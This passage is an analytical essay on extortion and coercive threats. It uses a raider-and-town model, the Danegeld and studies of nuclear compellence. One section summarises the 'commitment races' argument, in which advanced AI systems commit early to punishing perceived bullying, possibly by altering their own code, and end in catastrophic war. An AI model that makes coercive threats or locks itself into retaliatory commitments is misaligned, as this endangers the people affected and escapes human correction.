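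These conditions leave out some costs, and making a threat may be expensive. Baumann points out that this expense discourages extortion but can also push threateners toward larger threats and demands. If m were 10, the raider would lose 1.5 on each demand of 15. He would have to demand more than 17.5 to profit with the same share of towns paying.

Giving in may also cost more than the sum demanded, because it can encourage others to make threats. If F is the later losses from paying, the town should pay only when D + F is below pH. In the base case, refusing is better when F is more than 5, so a town that expects paying to lead to even one more successful demand of 15 should refuse the first.

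Several raiders may also threaten the same field, each wanting a separate payment. Baumann doubts that such "threat auctions" work very well for the threateners, because every extra demand makes giving in more expensive. The base case supports this view. Suppose each raider wants 15 and, if refused, has an independent one-in-four chance of burning the field. Paying two raiders costs 30, while refusing both costs 35 on average. Paying four costs 60, while refusing all four costs about 55, because the same wheat can burn only once. Refusing is then cheaper, so competition limits what the raiders can extract, but the chance of a fire rises to 68 percent.

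### Demands that come back

A town that treats every demand as if it were the last can lose more than a conqueror would have taken. Suppose the raider can always ruin 80 percent of whatever the town has left, and the town does not recover between his visits. The most he can extract each time is then a fifth of its holdings. If he asks for just under that, the town pays, and after five visits it has about 33 of its original 100. The raider has collected about 67, while the general would have spent 150 to take 50.

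Concessions do the town more harm if they make the raider stronger. Suppose the wall has ten towers, each adding 15 to the cost of storming it, and the raider demands that the townspeople pull one down. They would lose 15 by complying and an average of 20 by refusing, so they comply. He repeats the demand every year. Once seven towers are gone, the cost of seizing the town has fallen from 150 to 45. The town is worth 50 to a conqueror, so the raider can now seize it at a profit.

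Townspeople who looked ahead would refuse to give up the seventh tower, since losing it would expose them to conquest. Foresight protects them because one concession is plainly the dangerous one. Often no single concession stands out in this way. The American political scientist James Fearon studied such cases in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), where he modeled two states that repeatedly divide territory between them. In each round, one state proposes a division, and its rival either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them, and the chance of winning depends on how much territory each held beforehand, so a state that gives up land today is less likely to win a later war.

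The rival gives way even though both states see all of this coming. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. If c is the rival's cost of war, measured in years of enjoying the whole territory, and δ is the weight it gives next year relative to this one, the proposer can take c(1 − δ)² in each round. With c at 1 and δ at 0.9, that is 1 percent of the territory. Going to war over 1 percent is never worth it, so the rival's share falls from 50 percent to 40 in ten rounds and keeps falling. Eventually the rival holds so little that it would rather give up its independence quietly than fight a hopeless war. Fearon calls this "salami tactics," a term he takes from Schelling.

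If the same land had no effect on military strength, the proposer could take c(1 − δ), or 10 percent, at once, but the division would not change after that. When land does affect strength, the rival resists each demand much more strongly because it knows that conceding will weaken it, which slows its decline but does not stop it.

Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. Fearon calls a world "offense-dominant" if small changes in territory change the odds a lot, and "defense-dominant" if they change them little. Here, the terms instead refer to how the cost of seizing something compares with what it yields. In Fearon's offense-dominant world, the initially weaker state loses everything or nearly everything. In his defense-dominant world, the concessions lead to a stable division. For example, if extra land affects the odds half as much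 as in the simplest case, the numbers above lead to a division of 70 to 30. The smaller state would still have a 40 percent chance of winning a war, so it would fight rather than give up more.

This is some comfort to a small state threatened with invasion, but less to a town threatened with fire. In Fearon's model the threat is war, and the concessions stop because the smaller state has a chance of winning one. Townspeople who refuse a raider have no chance of recovering the wheat he burns. Strong walls may therefore end demands backed by the threat of assault without ending those backed by the threat of fire.

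Salami tactics are also limited by the size of each slice. If one concession would abruptly change the odds in a war, as giving up a river line or the Golan Heights might, the threatened state may fight at once, because the other side cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A threatener who wants to avoid a fight therefore does best to ask for things that seem to make little difference to those odds, such as money.

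### The Danegeld

The English kings who bought off Viking raiders are the best-known example of repeated payment. The English at the time called the payments *gafol*, meaning tribute, and later writers called them the Danegeld. According to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of annals that monks kept, the king's advisers first recommended paying in 991, after a defeat at Maldon in Essex, "because of the great destruction" that the Danes were causing along the coasts (translation from *The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle Entry for the Battle of Maldon*, a page from California State University, Northridge). Each later major payment was larger than the one before.

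| Year | Pounds | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | Defeat at Maldon and raids on the coast |
| 994 | 16,000 | A failed siege of London, then ravaging in the southeast |
| 1002 | 24,000 | Payment with food, in return for an end to the raids |
| 1007 | 36,000 | Payment with food, for two years of peace |
| 1012 | 48,000 | The sack of Canterbury and the murder of the archbishop |
| 1018 | 82,500 | A levy by the Danish king Cnut after he had conquered England |

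The siege of London in 994 fits the town's situation well. The raiders could not take the city, so they burned what lay outside it until King Æthelred paid. The English knew they were paying to stop the attacks. In 1002, according to *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle 1000-1049*, the king and his council agreed to pay on condition that the fleet "desist from their mischief." According to a passage quoted in *The Vikings Return*, the king and his councillors decided on the next payment for the good of the nation, although it was "hateful to them all."

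Conquest came in 1016, when, according to Project Gutenberg's *The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, Æthelred's son Edmund raised five armies against Cnut and relieved London but lost the decisive battle at Assingdon in Essex. Edmund kept Wessex until he died a few weeks later, and in 1017 Cnut took the whole kingdom. In 1018 he collected 72,000 pounds from England and another 10,500 from London, and most of his army went home to Denmark.

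The English may have financed their own conquest. They made five payments before it, totaling 134,000 pounds, and the food that went with some of them kept hostile armies in the field. Each payment after the first was between a third and three fifths larger than the one before, as one would expect if paying made the raiders stronger or taught them that England would pay.

There are also reasons to doubt that the payments made the invasion possible. The Norwegian leader Olaf Tryggvason, who took part in the raids of 994, kept the promise he made in return for payment and never attacked England again. In 1012 Æthelred began to raise an annual tax to hire Scandinavian warriors under Thorkell the Tall to defend the kingdom, so some of the money bought protection in the ordinary sense. The Chronicle attributes the defeat at Assingdon to the treachery of the nobleman Edric, who was the first to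 flee, and not to exhaustion after years of tribute. No one knows whether England would have held out longer if its kings had refused to pay, since refusal would have meant more burning. The payments do show that threats of ruin could repeatedly extract very large sums from a kingdom that went on resisting invasion.

The Danish kings kept threatening ruin after they had won. In 1041, two men of King Harthacnut's household came to Worcestershire to collect a heavy tax. The people killed them inside the minster, and the king ordered the whole shire laid waste. According to Project Gutenberg, the tribute that year was 21,099 pounds, plus 11,048 for thirty-two ships.

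## Judging whether a threat will be believed or refused

Once the town has refused, the raider would lose 5 by burning its wheat and gain nothing. If the townspeople work this out, they will expect him to ride home, and they won't pay. The base case assumes that he carries out one refused threat in four, but a raider who considered only his immediate losses would never carry one out.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, said that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. The web post *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a demand as extortion only if the extortionist would be worse off carrying out the threat than dropping it. A man who wanted the field burned anyway would easily convince the town that he would burn it. Slantchev (2014) observes in *National Security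 Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise loses something when it works.

### Critical risk

In Ellsberg's test, a threat works if the target thinks the chance of punishment is higher than its *critical risk*, the chance at which it would be equally well off complying or resisting. The town loses 15 if it pays and 80 if it refuses and the raider burns the wheat, so its critical risk is 15/80, or about 0.19.

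This is the ceiling pH rearranged to separate what the raider demands from what the town believes. He can lower the critical risk by demanding less, since a demand of 8 needs only a 10 percent chance of fire, or he can try to make a fire seem more likely. Only the town's belief matters here, so it may pay a raider who never burns anything but is falsely reputed to, and refuse one who always does because it thinks he is bluffing.

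*"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) compares critical risk with perceived risk to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but failed a few years later on North Vietnam, a far weaker opponent. Soviet leaders could take their missiles home without endangering their regime, and the American public and allies backed President Kennedy, so the critical risk was low and the perceived risk high. North Vietnam's leaders cared much more about the war in the South than many American officials realized, and they had less reason to believe that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats. A town in their position might face a demand worth 72 to it and would refuse unless it thought a fire at least 90 percent likely. The two crises differed in too many ways to prove the theory, but they show that an opponent's weakness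 is a poor guide to its critical risk.

### Making a threat hard to abandon

Ellsberg's lecture lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Suppose the raider puts up a forfeit by swearing in front of his men that he will give them horses worth 6 if he ever lets a refusal pass. If the victim refuses, the raider now loses 6 by backing down and 5 by burning the wheat, so he burns it.

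An automatic device goes further by taking the decision away from people. It deters only if the other side knows about it. Slantchev recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. Such a device is dangerous because a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite. American bombers on alert therefore flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it returned the decision to people.

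A threatener can also delegate the decision to someone less tempted to back down, which is why the French considered giving their military control of nuclear weapons. Or he can leave the other side to decide whether fighting starts. In Slantchev's simplified account of the Cuban crisis, both powers would have fought if attacked, but the American blockade left the Soviets to choose between turning back and starting the fight.

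Commitment can also make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Slantchev rejects the common rule of thumb that a credible threat must hurt the target more. Suppose the raider would lose 100 by burning the wheat and the town would lose 80, but he has already bound himself to burn it if the town refuses to pay. The town loses 80 by refusing and 15 by paying, so it pays. The ratio of the town's loss to the raider's matters mainly when the raider can still change his mind.

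Appearing irrational is an easy but unreliable way to make a threat believable. President Nixon wanted the Soviets and the North Vietnamese to think that he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but according to Slantchev, this didn't work.

### Threats left to chance

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out deliberately. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which one side creates a risk of disaster that neither fully controls and lets it continue until the other gives way.

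Slantchev illustrates this with a modified game of chess. If one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the middle of the board, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player cannot cross without causing the disaster. Suppose instead that the players roll a die each turn while both pieces are across, and only a six brings disaster. The second player can now risk crossing too, and whoever is less willing to bear the risk retreats. If neither retreats, the cumulative chance of disaster passes one half on the fourth roll.

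A smaller risk of fire also reduces the raider's average loss when a town refuses. Suppose the fire could easily spread to his own camp, so that he loses 60 instead of 5 by burning the wheat. If six towns in ten paid and he burned the wheat after every refusal, he would lose an average of 16 per threat. If the same share paid and he burned it after one refusal in four, he would gain an average of 2. A one-in-four risk is still above the town's critical risk of 0.19, so he does not need to make the fire certain.

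The risk of war has to be large enough to frighten the target but small enough for the threatener to bear, and sometimes no level of risk meets both conditions. In Slantchev's example, a defender faces a challenger who may be weak or tough. A weak challenger backs down only if the risk of war is above 80 percent, while a tough one always fights. If the defender's only threat is certain war, he should give in once he is more than 80 percent sure that the challenger is tough. If he can choose the level of risk, he can hold out until he is 83 percent sure. Leaving war to chance therefore helps the defender only within a narrow range of beliefs in this example, though the gain would differ with other payoffs.

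In practice, nobody sets the risk precisely. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, argue that both sides lost control of it in the Cuban missile crisis. Their model, with parameters taken from historical accounts, puts the peak probability of nuclear war at 60 percent. That figure depends on their reading of the history, but even a much lower one would be alarming. A state can also create a risk of nuclear war without involving its nuclear forces. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models states that would not deliberately start a nuclear war over the disputed asset but might fight a conventional war that could become nuclear.

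The side willing to run the greater risk does not necessarily win. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a 1987 game-theoretic model of nuclear crises, found inconsistencies in several analyses that suggested it does. Slantchev explains that a state less willing to run risks can still win by bluffing, as long as its opponent is unsure how willing it is. A defender's known toughness can even work against him. If only very determined challengers dare to escalate against him, he will take any escalation as a sign of determination and may be more inclined to give way.

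### The chain-store paradox

A raider with many towns to visit seems to have a reason to burn the first one that refuses, because doing so would frighten the rest. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten showed a problem with this reasoning, using the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local merchant decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If he stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If he opens, the chain can share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns nothing.

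The chain would like to ruin the first few merchants and scare off the others. Selten reasoned backward from the last town:

1. In the twentieth town, the chain has nobody left to scare. It earns 2 by sharing and nothing by fighting, so it shares. The merchant can foresee this, so he opens his shop.
2. In the nineteenth town, the chain's only reason to fight would be to scare the twentieth merchant, but he will open his shop whatever happens. The chain therefore shares here too, and the nineteenth merchant also opens.
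3. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town, then to the seventeenth, and so on back to the first.

All 20 merchants open, and the chain earns 40. It would have earned 100 if it had scared them all off. Selten called this result a paradox because he accepted the logic but doubted that a sensible manager would act on it. He said that in the chain's place he would fight the early entrants.

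The same argument applies to a raider who visits 20 towns. He won't burn the last town's wheat, so it refuses. The nineteenth town knows that burning its wheat wouldn't frighten the twentieth, so it refuses too. The same reasoning holds for each earlier town, back to the first, so none of them pays him.

### Restoring reputation with a small doubt

The backward argument requires every town to be certain that the raider dislikes burning wheat and that the other towns are certain of it too. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that slight doubt about this is enough to make reputation matter again.

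Suppose there is a small chance that the raider is proud and burns the wheat whenever a town refuses to pay. Otherwise he is an ordinary raider, who burns wheat only when he gains by it. An ordinary raider won't burn anything in the last town, so that town pays only if it thinks the chance that he is proud is above 0.19.

In the next-to-last town, an ordinary raider has a reason to burn the wheat, since it makes him look proud. But if he always burned it, the last town would learn nothing about him from a fire. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, he burns just often enough for a fire to raise the last town's suspicion that he is proud to 0.19, at which point it might either pay or refuse. If the chance that he is proud was s before the fire, the overall chance of a fire in the next-to-last town is s/0.19. That town therefore pays when s/0.19 is above 0.19, that is, when s is above 0.035. Each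 step further from the end multiplies the threshold by 0.19 again.

| Towns left, including this one | Suspicion above which the town pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.0066 |
| 4 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.0002 |

If the towns think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the raider is proud, the first 16 pay without testing him, and he collects 240 before the seventeenth refuses. If they were certain he was not proud, he would collect nothing.

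A refusal early in the round can help the raider. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with 20 targets who might want one of them to resist, because punishing that one gets the other 19 to comply. In the base case, burning one field costs the raider 5, and the other 19 towns pay him 285 in total.

Slantchev notes that reputation works well only when the parties care enough about the future, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and take conduct in one dispute as evidence about the next. If towns never exchange news, a raider has to build his reputation afresh in each one. A town that he visits repeatedly can also exploit any doubt he has about whether its people are too proud ever to pay. Kreps and Wilson also studied this case of two-sided doubt and found that it resembles a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the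 other will give in first.

### When refusing pays

The town also has to consider its reputation, because refusing now may avert later demands. On average, refusing costs the town 5 more than paying, so it is worthwhile if the chance of averting a later demand of 15 is above one third. If refusing could avert three such demands, the chance of averting all three only has to be above one ninth.

A town may do better with a fixed policy of never paying than by deciding case by case. Suppose a town known to pay receives ten demands in a generation and loses 150 in total. A town known never to pay loses 20 on average each time a raider threatens it, so it loses less overall if its policy deters more than a quarter of the raiders. If raiders burned the wheat after every refusal, the town would lose 80 per threat, and the policy would have to deter more than four in five.

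The base case suggests that a town known to refuse would deter many raiders. A raider who visits a town that is certain to refuse loses 2.25 on average, including the ride. But he may come anyway if its neighbors are willing to pay, because burning its fields would help persuade them to do so. Refusing is therefore safest for a town whose neighbors also refuse or never hear what happened to it.

The policy has the same weakness as the threat. Once the raider is standing in the field with a lit torch, a fire may look almost certain, and the townspeople would rather lose 15 than 80. If he expects them to give in then, the policy won't deter him. The town needs a way to bind itself, such as a law against paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the target publicly announce it will never give in, so that it would lose credibility if it did. The same essay cites the American policy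 of refusing terrorists' ransom demands.

A leader can also avoid giving in to a threat by being unreachable when it is made. Slantchev tells how King Boris III of Bulgaria, an ally of Germany in the Second World War, disappeared on a two-week hunting trip when the Germans were pressing him to deport the country's Jews, and so could not receive their threats. Slantchev credits such evasions with saving Bulgaria's 50,000 Jews, but he leaves out the more than 11,000 Jews deported from territory that Bulgaria occupied.

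### Committing first

The advantage goes to whichever side first convinces the other that it is committed. The town will pay if it learns in time that the raider has bound himself to burn it after a refusal. But if the raider learns in time that the town has bound itself never to pay, he has nothing to gain by coming.

Slantchev shows how large this advantage can be in a crisis between two equal states. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. When they choose at the same time, one solution is that each escalates with a probability of 20 percent and loses 0.2 on average. A state that first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and shows this to its rival, gains 1 for certain.

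Both sides can see this advantage, so both may rush to commit without knowing what the other has done. Schelling imagined two people haggling over a house by mail. Each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the sale falls through even though both wanted it. In the late 1950s, China and India pushed troops into a mountainous frontier where they had never agreed on a border. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, regard this as a case of both sides committing themselves. Although neither country wanted a war, they could not back down, and they fought one in 1962.

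Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalized the danger. His argument concerns *consequentialists*, agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputations. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they committed.

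The race is dangerous because it rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems both resolve early on to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different standard of fairness, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, the small difference between the two standards leads to all-out war. The same could happen to the town if it had bound itself to pay no more than 12 and the raider had bound himself to burn the wheat for anything less than 15. He would then burn the wheat over a gap of 3, causing a loss of 80.

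One objection is that capable agents would see such a disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit early, so they may have to choose before they become that wise. A second objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people can't bind themselves to lifelong vengeance at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that this is a big problem, but he says the possibility deserves study.

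Later writers disagree about how worried to be. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds some common arguments for this overconfident. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent could resist another's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This left a weaker claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster. That would help with the gap of 3 but wouldn't end the race.

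### When each side can predict the other

Better prediction may not settle the matter. If the raider can foresee that the town will refuse, he has no reason to threaten it. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that prediction may also help the raider. He could bind himself to burn the wheat if the town refuses, and the town, foreseeing this, would pay. Even two programs that could read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly would have no obvious solution.

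Refusal and payment are both stable outcomes. If the town will refuse whatever happens, the raider does best to stay home. If the raider will burn the wheat after any refusal, the town does best to pay. Even if each side can predict the other perfectly, that doesn't determine which of them gets to adopt a fixed policy and which has to adapt.

The side that predicts less well may even have the advantage. If the town can predict the raider but he can't predict the town, he can commit to carrying out his threat and be sure that the town knows. The town can commit to refusing, but he can't see that it has, so its commitment does little to keep him away. Under some theories of rational choice, the town should still refuse, because it should consider how its disposition affects the raider's prediction and therefore whether he threatens it at all. A policy of refusing works against a raider who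 threatens only towns he expects to pay, but not against one who has already resolved to threaten everyone.

### Why costlier conflict can bring more challenges

Baliga and Sjöström show that people don't always provoke each other less when fighting would do them more harm. In their model, two players each hold part of a territory, and each decides whether to challenge the other by irrevocably claiming more. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. The winner of a fight takes the whole territory, and the fight harms both players.

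Suppose two equally strong players value land almost in proportion to its area, and moving first brings no military advantage. A player who fights has an even chance of getting everything, so if his losses from fighting equal a tenth of the territory's value, fighting is worth about 40 percent of the territory to him. He will concede a claim that leaves him at least that much. If his losses equal three tenths, he will settle for 20 percent. Greater losses from fighting therefore let a challenger demand more, which makes a challenge more tempting. They also raise the chance that both players will challenge at once and end up fighting.

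Raising the cost of conflict makes fighting more likely until the cost is so high that a player would give up everything to avoid conflict, after which it makes fighting less likely. A challenger can't demand more than everything, so further increases in cost only make him more afraid that the other player will challenge too. If the whole territory is worth 1, the turning point comes when the cost of conflict plus the first mover's added chance of winning equals one half.

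The result holds only if the players are alike in strength, holdings, preferences and losses from conflict, each additional piece of land is worth less to them than the one before, and a player would rather concede a small enough claim than fight. Each must also be very uncertain how much the other would lose by making a challenge. The turning point doesn't carry over to the town and the raider, because they aren't alike and the model concerns seizing land, not burning wheat. But the first step still applies to the town, since the more it stands to lose by refusing, the more a raider can demand.

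How much a defender could lose in a war also affects what it should build. Baliga and Sjöström find that a state may weaken its position by building settlements on its territory. Defeat could then do it more harm, so it becomes more willing to give up part of the land to avoid war, and this encourages its rival to challenge it.

### Signs of a misjudged threat

Treating the ability to carry out a threat as proof that it is credible is one sign of misjudgment. The United States could have destroyed Moscow, but Slantchev doubts that it could credibly have threatened to do so over a Soviet invasion of a small, distant country. An estimate that lists what the threatener could destroy, but not what he would lose by doing it or how he has committed himself to it, gives the harm (H) without the probability that he would inflict it (p).

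A threat's success in one dispute is weak evidence that a threat will be believed in another. Ellsberg suspected that some American officials learned from the Cuban missile crisis to trust gradual pressure, which they then tried on North Vietnam, where the demand and the stakes were different.

A rational target may pay or refuse. Paying 15 to avoid an expected loss of 20 makes sense for a town that considers only this harvest, but that calculation ignores later demands. Selten's argument implies that no sensible town will pay, but only if the towns have no doubts about the raider. The raider would gain 14 per threat if every town paid and lose 2.25 if none did. The base case figure of 7.5 assumes that six towns in ten pay, and an analyst can find the real share only by looking at how actual targets have behaved.

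## Checking the estimate against nuclear threats and ransomware

The base case assumes that six towns in ten give in to the raider. We can check this figure against how often real targets have given in to nuclear powers and ransomware gangs. Nuclear powers come closest to having vast power to destroy and little power to seize, because a bomb that kills a city's defenders also ruins the city. Ransomware gangs lock or copy an organization's files and demand money. They can't take the money themselves either, but harming a victim who refuses takes them almost no effort.

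### How often nuclear states get their way

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. They say a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize what he demands, and if carrying out the threat would do him little harm. Nuclear weapons, they argue, offer neither advantage. A raider outside a strong wall also lacks the first, since he can't threaten to seize the grain, so he depends on being able to burn it without much harm to himself. The same is true of anyone making threats where defense has the advantage against conquest.

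Using nuclear weapons would harm the state that used them even if the victim could not hit back. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, expect that a state using them to extract a concession would face sanctions and isolation, push other countries to build their own bombs and drive some into alliances against it. A state might accept these consequences to save itself from destruction, but a state making demands rarely faces that danger.

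The test of the argument used 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. In each case, the challenger demanded a material change and threatened force, either in words or through an action such as moving troops. The data exclude demands between states already at war.

Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no military force. The United States and its allies won the 1991 Gulf War, but their ultimatum to Iraq before the war failed by this standard because Iraq would not leave Kuwait until they attacked.

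More than 30 percent of the threats succeeded. The success rate was 20 percent for challengers with nuclear weapons and 32 percent for those without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent.

These raw rates are not evidence that nuclear weapons make threats fail. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other influences, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29 percent chance of success for nuclear challengers and 41 percent for other challengers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found no nuclear advantage when they compared arsenal sizes, or when they counted partial compliance and minor fighting as success.

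Some of the failures are striking because the target had so little to lose by complying. North Korea refused to release the *Pueblo*, a captured American ship, in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979. A target should comply when D is below pH. Since D was small and H was the harm from a nuclear attack, refusing made sense only if these governments thought p was very close to zero or valued defiance highly.

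The ten successes by nuclear states come from seven crises. Only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack. In 1994, for instance, the United States, Britain and France got the Bosnian Serbs to pull heavy artillery back from Sarajevo without mentioning nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

In the same year and journal, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kroenig (2013) reports that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents have won international crises more often. He attributes this to a larger arsenal reducing the damage a state expects from a nuclear war, which lets it run a greater risk of war and so outlast its opponent.

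The two studies used different data. Kroenig used a collection of international crises, about 85 percent of which, as Sechser and Fuhrmann point out, involved no coercive threat. For example, in 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The Soviet Union denounced the rescue, and the collection records a American victory and a Soviet defeat, though the Americans had demanded nothing from the Soviets. The collection also mixes victories won by fighting with victories won by threats. Winning a crisis in this collection may therefore have little to do with extortion.

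Kroenig in turn thinks Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be faulty, because neither conventional strength nor the stakes reliably predict in them whether a threat succeeds, and some supplementary results suggest that weakness helps. One of his readers suggested that weak states may make threats only when they are likely to succeed, since a failed threat against a stronger state could ruin them. Kroenig replied that the tests for such effects in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix ruled this out.

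A year later Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger reanalyzed the same threats, but only those made since 1945. Their summary of the results, Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), confirms that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. But nuclear states made threats, and so succeeded, far more often relative to their opportunities.

| Challengers since 1945 | Threats | Successes | Success rate | Threats per opportunity | Successes per opportunity |
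|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear weapons | 49 | 10 | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Without nuclear weapons | 69 | 16 | 23% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 69,000 |

The table also shows that most of the gap between 20 and 32 percent came from including the years before 1945, when threats by non-nuclear states worked more often.

Kroenig and his colleagues conclude that nuclear weapons embolden states to make threats, and they note that all 49 threats by nuclear states targeted countries with smaller arsenals or none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear powers include most of the countries with worldwide interests and armies, which would have had more disputes than other countries even without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated both who makes threats and whose threats succeed, controlled for other causes of crises, and found nuclear states no more likely to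 make threats. As for the 49 targets, few nuclear powers have had many chances to threaten a state with a larger arsenal, and for decades the United States had none.

The success rates can't settle the question either. In his review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues 2020), Kyle Beardsley points out that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. If we treat each threat as independent, the figures in the table are compatible with nuclear weapons lowering the success rate by as much as 18 percentage points or raising it by as much as 12.

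Beardsley also notes that states may acquire nuclear weapons because they are ambitious or have struggled to get their way. Comparing them with other states then mixes the effect of the weapons with the effects of that ambition or difficulty.

His most important criticism is that states with more leverage are likely to demand more. Suppose a raider becomes able to do twice as much harm, so that H rises from 80 to 160 and the ceiling from 20 to 40. If he doubles his demand to 30, six towns in ten may still pay. His success rate would be unchanged, but his average gain would rise from 7.5 to 16.5. A study that measures only the success rate, y, would miss this increase because the threatener's income depends on yD.

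### Threats that were actually nuclear

Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions and that the debate has neglected how states enter and leave crises. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they found a nuclear threat in only six of the fifty or so pairs in which a nuclear state was the challenger. When South Africa told its neighbors in the 1980s to stop helping the African National Congress, for example, its bombs played no part in the threat.

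They therefore looked for every case since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They found ten threats in nine disputes, and three of the ten succeeded.

| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Did the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No, they probably left for other reasons |
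| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Not at first, but a second threat did |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No, Egypt probably complied for other reasons |
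| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Several entries are also debatable. Sechser and Fuhrmann count Suez as a success, and Beardsley observes that the Soviet Union could equally be called the challenger in 1962, since it got American missiles removed from Turkey and assurances for the Cuban government.

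Downes and Glaser expect nuclear threats mainly when a state has a lot at stake, cares more about the issue than its target does, has a nuclear advantage, can't get what it wants with conventional forces and doesn't feel bound by the norm against using nuclear weapons. These conditions rarely occur together, and even when they do, they don't simply predict success. Targets can see most of them in advance, so a target that cares little or is badly outmatched will usually give way early in a crisis. The states still in dispute when someone makes a nuclear threat therefore tend to be evenly matched, and the outcome depends on what each reveals about its determination during the crisis.

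The exception is a threat that the target did not foresee. In that case, a large nuclear advantage should help the threatener. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until Hiroshima, so it could not have taken the bomb into account earlier. The Cuban crisis also involved some surprise, because the Soviet leader Khrushchev had expected to install his missiles before anyone noticed them.

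The three successes fit the raider's arithmetic fairly well. Japan's enemy had just carried out its threat once, and Japan could not retaliate in kind, so p was high and K was low. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked China only to resume talks, so D was small. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) interprets those Soviet threats as coercive diplomacy rather than evidence that Moscow meant to strike. The Cuban demand was larger, but the Soviet Union received something in exchange.

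One of the failures shows that a threat can fail before its credibility becomes an issue. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to get Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle. He wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice, so he kept the alert too limited to be convincing. He also failed to connect it clearly to Vietnam, so the Soviets had to guess what he wanted them to do.

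### Concessions that leave no threat to count

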